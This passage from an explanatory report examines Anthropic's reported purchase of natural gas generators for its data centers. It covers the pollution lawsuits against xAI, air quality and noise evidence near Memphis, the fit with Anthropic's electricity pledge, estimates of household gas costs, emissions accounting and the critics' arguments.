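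The federal government sided with xAI. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, supported by a Pentagon declaration that the military relies on xAI's AI model. Mississippi's governor also wanted the court to dismiss the lawsuit (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). EPA's administrator backed the motion in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, 2026), even though the agency had stated in its own January rule that trailer-mounted turbines could count as stationary.

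Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI but could not end it over the group's objection. The order did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), she ruled that the plant was not a mobile source and that citizen suits under the Act are constitutional. Brown found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but the court did not have to accept that position. The case can now proceed, though xAI could still win.

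The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and it concerns turbines, so a company with piston engines on trailers could still try the same argument. But it shows that a state regulator's assurance may not protect a company from a lawsuit. Anthropic would be safer getting full permits before installing anything.

xAI's public response is that it is quickly replacing the temporary turbines with the permitted plant and investing in new emission controls for those that remain. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which rents computing at the Colossus data centers, said that the company was talking to community members and officials in Memphis, including the mayor, according to Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*.

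### Did the turbines make the air worse?

In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis modeled emissions from the turbines at the first Colossus site. They estimated that fine particles would increase by about 1%, in an area where levels already exceeded the federal limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the data center opened. But the model relied on emissions that xAI had reported, and the nearest neighborhoods had no permanent air monitors.

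Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working for TIME, used satellites to study nitrogen dioxide. The average concentration had risen by 3%, but peaks were 79% higher immediately around the data center and 9% higher in Boxtown, a nearby neighborhood. Even short spikes can matter, because nitrogen dioxide can cause breathing problems within hours.

The city's tests covered only two days in June 2025, so they could easily have missed such spikes. MLK50 (2025), a Memphis news site, points out that the city called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring".

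The evidence of an increase is stronger at Southaven, where xAI installed many more turbines. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) found that they raised nitrogen dioxide in the air above the area by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 US urban locations since 2020. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) also detected the plant's emissions, using hourly measurements from a NASA satellite instrument.

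Satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the instrument, so they can't show exactly how much of it people breathe at street level. Neither paper is a study of illness among residents.

*Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that residents' own monitors recorded fine-particle levels above the federal annual standard at three sites in the area between November 2025 and March 2026. The results do not show that xAI was the source, and the area also has a refinery and other industry. The county health department rejected the comparison with the standard because EPA has not approved these low-cost monitors for regulatory use.

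xAI's permanent turbines could cause $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage, including early deaths, asthma and hospital visits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The center commissioned the study and represents the NAACP. Scaling the figure up to Anthropic's 1.7 GW would be misleading, because the same generators would affect far fewer people in an empty part of west Texas than in a Memphis suburb.

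### Noise and local consent

Exhaust catalysts don't solve the problem of noise. An NAACP member who lives less than a mile from the Southaven plant wears earplugs at night. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* reports that other residents have proposed a class action, claiming that the noise lowers their home values and quality of life. The companies have asked the court to throw out several of the claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories". xAI has promised to spend millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines.

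A plant with many small engines needs careful soundproofing. If 544 identical engines ran at the same distance from a listener, together they would be 27 decibels louder than one. Most people would hear that as roughly six times as loud. Enclosures, exhaust silencers and distance from homes can reduce the noise.

Local voters may also object to the data center itself. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, found that majorities favored tighter limits in at least 46 of about 50 local data center measures in 2026, according to a summary that EconoTimes published after the November elections. Such measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these results may not reflect opinion in other communities. The summary also doesn't separate objections to gas generators from concerns about electricity bills, water or land.

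Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so a site outside city limits could face fewer local restrictions. Elsewhere, a local vote could block Anthropic's data center even if its generators had all the required air permits.

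## Does the purchase fit what Anthropic has promised on energy and climate?

The purchase mostly fits Anthropic's February 2026 promise to protect electricity customers, and it breaks no climate promise because the company never promised to use clean power. On-site generators avoid straining the grid, but they could still raise household bills by pushing up gas prices, perhaps by $5 a year for a home with gas heating. As of August 2026, Anthropic had no net-zero target and had not published its emissions. Critics are right that the purchase conflicts with the company's responsible image. Speed is the best defense of buying gas generators, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic has announced no clean power to go with them.

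### The February 2026 electricity pledge

Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause for consumers. It named two causes. A new data center often needs power lines and substations, and utilities can pass part of that cost on to other customers. The extra demand also raises the price of electricity itself.

| Promise | Fit with the purchase |
| --- | --- |
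| Pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers | Good. An off-grid site needs no upgrades, and the promise would still apply if the site connected later |
| Work to bring "net-new" generation online to match its needs | Fairly good, but the generators would cover only a small part of those needs |
| Estimate and cover price effects where new generation isn't online | Good for electricity demand, unclear for gas prices |
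| Cut power use when demand on the grid peaks | Good, if the site has a grid connection |
| Address environmental impacts | Unknown, because Anthropic has announced no pollution controls for the generators |

Anthropic makes these commitments directly for only the data centers it develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, such as SpaceX's near Memphis, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The generators would probably go to a new site built for Anthropic, so the full pledge should apply.

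The generators could count as "net-new" because they would be new machines and would keep a large customer from drawing on existing power plants. But OnePWR had already ordered them, and without Anthropic's purchase, another buyer might have used them to supply someone else. The pledge also doesn't define "match." Gas generators can follow a data center's demand hour by hour, which solar panels alone cannot do. But 1.7 GW is far less than Anthropic will need, so the company would have to find new generation for its other sites too.

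At a site with a grid connection, Anthropic could easily cut its demand on the grid at peak times by running the generators instead of turning off its chips. This would help most on hot afternoons. During a winter storm, the generators would need more gas just as homes were using more of it for heating.

Anthropic's environmental promise is the vaguest of the five. It mentions water-efficient cooling but sets no limits on air pollution or greenhouse gases. Installing catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides would be an obvious way to keep the promise.

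### How on-site generators can raise household bills

A data center with its own generators competes with households for gas instead of electricity. If the added demand raises the price of gas, homes with gas heating pay more. Electricity bills can rise too, because gas plants often set the price in wholesale power markets. Udinmwen (2026) warns in *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators* that the purchase could raise gas prices, but gives no figure.

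A rough estimate starts with the generators' gas use, about 0.3% of the US total at 80% output. Suppose that each 1% increase in demand raises the price by 3%. From a starting price of $4 per million Btu, the increase would be:

0.3% × 3 × $4 = 3.6 cents per million Btu

The table applies this to a home that uses 10.5 MWh of electricity and 60 million Btu of gas a year. It assumes that gas plants set the electricity price and burn 7.5 million Btu per MWh. The last column shows the effect if a tenth of the 143 GW of gas plants planned for US data centers ran the same way.

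| | Anthropic's generators | A tenth of the planned gas plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in US gas demand | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Increase in gas price per million Btu | $0.036 | $0.30 |
| Added to a yearly electricity bill | $2.80 | $24 |
| Added to a yearly gas bill | $2.20 | $18 |
| **Total for the home** | **$5** | **$42** |

The effect could be several times larger in a cold winter or near a crowded pipeline. It should shrink over the years as drilling companies respond to higher prices. Regulated utilities may take a long time to pass price changes on.

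Five dollars a year is very little for one home, but all US gas buyers together would pay about $1.2 billion more, three times what Anthropic would spend on fuel. Most of the extra money would go to gas producers.

Buying power from the grid would not have avoided this price increase if the grid had met the demand with more gas. A new combined-cycle plant would have burned about a quarter less gas than the generators, so most of the increase comes from using gas rather than from generating power on site. Buying from the grid would also have directly raised electricity prices in a region short of power plants.

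It is unclear whether Anthropic would compensate anyone for higher gas prices. It has promised in general terms to cover "electricity price increases that consumers face", which could include increases caused by expensive gas. But its specific promise to estimate and pay for price effects applies only where new generation isn't online, and the generators would be new generation. The pledge does not cover higher bills for gas heating.

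### What has Anthropic promised on climate?

By August 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, set a net-zero target or published a sustainability report, according to Raimonde and Maxwell. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have net-zero goals and report their emissions, although their emissions are rising quickly as they build data centers. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026), by TIME's climate correspondent, notes that Anthropic plans to rely on gas for its new data centers but has said little about the consequences for the climate.

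Anthropic's energy policy allows for gas. In its July 2025 report *Building AI in America*, the company supported faster permits and an "all-of-the-above" approach to power. It also expected that solar power, batteries and geothermal energy might be cheaper options before advanced nuclear reactors become available, according to OraCore's *Anthropic buys carbon removal, skips clean power*, which summarizes an article in Heatmap. No single purchase could contradict a policy of using every energy source. A fairer test is whether Anthropic also buys other kinds of power, and in June 2026 it had no publicly announced contract for clean power.

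That month Anthropic joined Frontier, a group of companies that promise in advance to buy carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. These promises help young carbon removal companies raise money before they have much to sell. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) lists Anthropic with Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce and H&M Group among the buyers. The $915 million is the combined total for all the buyers and brings Frontier's commitments to $1.8 billion.

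Carbon removal is still tiny compared with the emissions of a large power plant. Frontier counts only "tens of thousands of tons" delivered in its first four years. At 80% output, Anthropic's generators would emit about 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, so they would emit that much in less than a week. At an assumed price of $300 a tonne, the full $915 million would pay to remove about 3 million tonnes, which the generators would emit in roughly seven months.

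Frontier's purpose is to make carbon removal cheaper, so the tonnes it buys now are a poor measure of its value. But according to OraCore, Frontier's head, Hannah Bebbington Valori, agrees that buyers should also cut their own emissions. Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, argues that companies should look for the investments that help the climate most, which could mean financing a geothermal plant or a power line. By that standard, joining Frontier could be a good use of Anthropic's money even though it does little about the emissions from these generators.

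Anthropic may be preparing to buy clean power. In March and April, months before it agreed to buy the generators, it hired three people with experience in clean energy or the grid. One had worked on clean energy for Google's data centers, and another had found power for Meta's. Anthropic also advertised an accounting job that involves power purchase agreements and renewable energy certificates.

### How do its data centers compare with others?

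Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centers, found that Anthropic's data centers had the second-highest carbon intensity among its peers, behind only xAI's. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, so a high figure means dirty power, regardless of the company's size. Cleanview gave the data to Heatmap, and OraCore's summary does not list the companies Cleanview compared or their scores.

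A tracker from the campaign group Climate Power gave a milder picture in July. According to Trellis, it uses Cleanview's list of planned and operating data centers and gives equal weight to on-site gas generation and the local grid's carbon intensity. Changemakr's *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions* lists the July 24 scores, which are out of 100 and higher for cleaner power.

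| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 68 |
| Microsoft | 64 |
| Google | 61 |
| Meta | 61 |
| Anthropic | 59 |
| OpenAI | 56 |
| Oracle | 51 |
| xAI | 6 |

The weighting affects the order. Oracle scored lower than Google and Meta even though its power had a lower average carbon intensity. Rankings based on planned sites can also change quickly, and some of those sites may never open.

By November 9, Anthropic had a bigger air pollution footprint than xAI and SpaceX, according to Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). A footprint measures total pollution, so a company can have a larger one just because it plans more data centers. The July score measured how clean the power was, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much dirtier Anthropic's power became.

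The November result probably leaves out the OnePWR generators, because the tracker is based on a list of sites and these generators have no known site. Climate Power's president, Lori Lodes, also said the purchase made an already poor record "even worse", which suggests the group had not yet counted it.

### Whose emissions would they be?

Most companies count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary standards that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from equipment the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers those from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers.

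Raimonde and Maxwell report that companies renting computing may be able to count the data center's emissions in Scope 3. If Anthropic has done this for most of its computing, its Scope 1 emissions are probably very small. If Anthropic ran the OnePWR generators itself at 80% output, it would add about 6 to 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to its Scope 1 emissions, including unburned methane in the exhaust.

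The standards let a company set the boundary by operational control, financial control or share of ownership. The table assumes Anthropic uses operational control, which generally assigns direct emissions to whoever has authority over how the equipment runs.

| Arrangement | Where Anthropic would report the exhaust |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic owns and runs the generators | Scope 1 |
| A contractor runs them under Anthropic's policies | Usually Scope 1 |
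| Anthropic leases them to an operator and buys the electricity | Usually Scope 2 |
| The operator uses them to power computing that Anthropic rents | Usually Scope 3 |

Leaks from gas wells and pipelines would count as Scope 3 in every case. If Anthropic used the financial control method of emissions accounting, it might have to count the generators' emissions as Scope 1 even if another company ran them, depending on the terms of the lease.

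Moving the emissions to Scope 2 could make them look smaller. Companies report two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure reflects the power supply where they operate, while the market-based figure also accounts for clean energy certificates, each of which represents one MWh of clean electricity generated somewhere. Heatmap's *The Obscure Philosophical Battle That Could Reshape the Clean Energy Economy* explains that a company can report zero market-based emissions by buying enough certificates, even if the certificates come from solar farms that would have operated anyway.

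Anthropic could therefore lease the generators to an operator, buy 11.9 million certificates a year, and possibly report no market-based emissions from the electricity, even though the generators would burn just as much gas. Reporting their emissions under Scope 1 would be more honest, because certificates cannot reduce Scope 1 emissions. A proposed change to the standards would require certificates to come from the same grid region and hour as the electricity used, but Heatmap expects the revision to take until at least the end of 2027.

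### What does California require?

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. According to Raimonde and Maxwell, these companies must report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in November 2026, including emissions outside California. Scope 3 reporting should follow in 2027, though business groups have lobbied against the law and the state has already postponed its deadlines once.

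Anthropic told Bloomberg in August that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its emissions and comply. It is unclear whether Anthropic has filed its first report.

That report would not show the generators in any case, because SB 253 asks for emissions from the previous fiscal year. If the first generators started running in 2027, their emissions would appear in a 2028 report at the earliest. The first report could still show how Anthropic counts emissions from rented computing, since a very low total would suggest that it has placed most of its data centers in Scope 3.

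Owning the generators could make Anthropic's emissions more visible than renting would. SB 253 already covers Scope 1, so the company would have to report the generators' emissions even if the state delayed or dropped the Scope 3 rules.

### The critics' case

Environmental groups criticized Anthropic around the time of its stock market listing. *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) reports that Greenpeace accused the company of asking investors to join it in "throwing the planet into the climate furnace". Lodes argued that Anthropic could not claim to be the responsible alternative while copying Elon Musk's use of gas. She wanted it to spend the money on clean power and on protecting the communities near its data centers.

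The climate writer Ketan Joshi made a similar case before the generator purchase. Joshi (2026), *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, responded to Anthropic's agreement to use Musk's data centers and blamed panic and impatience for the worst effects of the industry's growth. The purchase fits that description well, since its main advantage is an earlier start.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that researchers and investors had also raised concerns about environmental, social and governance risks. The IPO still raised a record amount, so these concerns evidently did not deter enough buyers to matter.

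The critics' strongest objections are to Anthropic's limited disclosure and its lack of a plan. Anthropic built its reputation on warning about the dangers of its own technology, yet it had published less about its emissions than many ordinary companies. It also has not explained how long it will run the generators on gas or what would replace them. Comparisons with Musk are weaker, because Anthropic has not installed generators without permits and could still choose effective pollution controls.

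Critics also point to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Its directors probably have to consider the neighbors of its power plants, but they only have to balance competing interests, and that duty does not forbid pollution. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a neighbor would have to rely on environmental law.

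### How well do the arguments for gas hold up?

Anthropic has not publicly defended the purchase. It would probably argue that gas generators are quick to install, reliable and less of a burden on electricity customers than a grid connection. In February Anthropic argued that the United States needed to build data centers quickly to stay competitive in AI and protect national security.

Speed is the most convincing of these arguments for the company. The generators could arrive a year or two before a grid connection, and that time is worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. But the public may not benefit as much, because the profits go to Anthropic while everyone shares the damage from the emissions. Speed also justifies gas only until something cleaner is available, and the generators could run for 15 years or more.

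The reliability argument is stronger against solar and wind power alone than against a mix of sources. At an assumed $1,300 per kilowatt, $3.4 billion could buy about 2.6 GW of solar panels. With a load factor of 25%, they would produce 5.7 million MWh a year, about half as much as the generators at 80% output, and nothing at night. Spending the whole sum on solar would therefore not have powered the same data center. However, an off-grid gas plant that depends on a single pipeline could lose its fuel supply if that pipeline failed.

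Sparing electricity customers higher bills is a good reason to pay for new generation, but not a reason to choose gas over other sources. A new solar farm with batteries would also add supply, without raising demand for gas.

Anthropic could reduce the climate cost without giving up the early start. Suppose it built enough solar power to cut the generators' average output from 80% to 60%:

1.7 GW × 20% ÷ 25% = 1.36 GW of solar panels

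The panels would cost about $1.8 billion, or $195 million a year over 25 years at a 10% return. Each year they would save $101 million in fuel and avoid 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The remaining cost, before maintenance and any extra batteries, is $94 million a year, or about $70 per tonne avoided. That is much cheaper than carbon removal, which can cost hundreds of dollars a tonne. The $94 million is about 0.5% of the yearly price of the computing that the generators could support.
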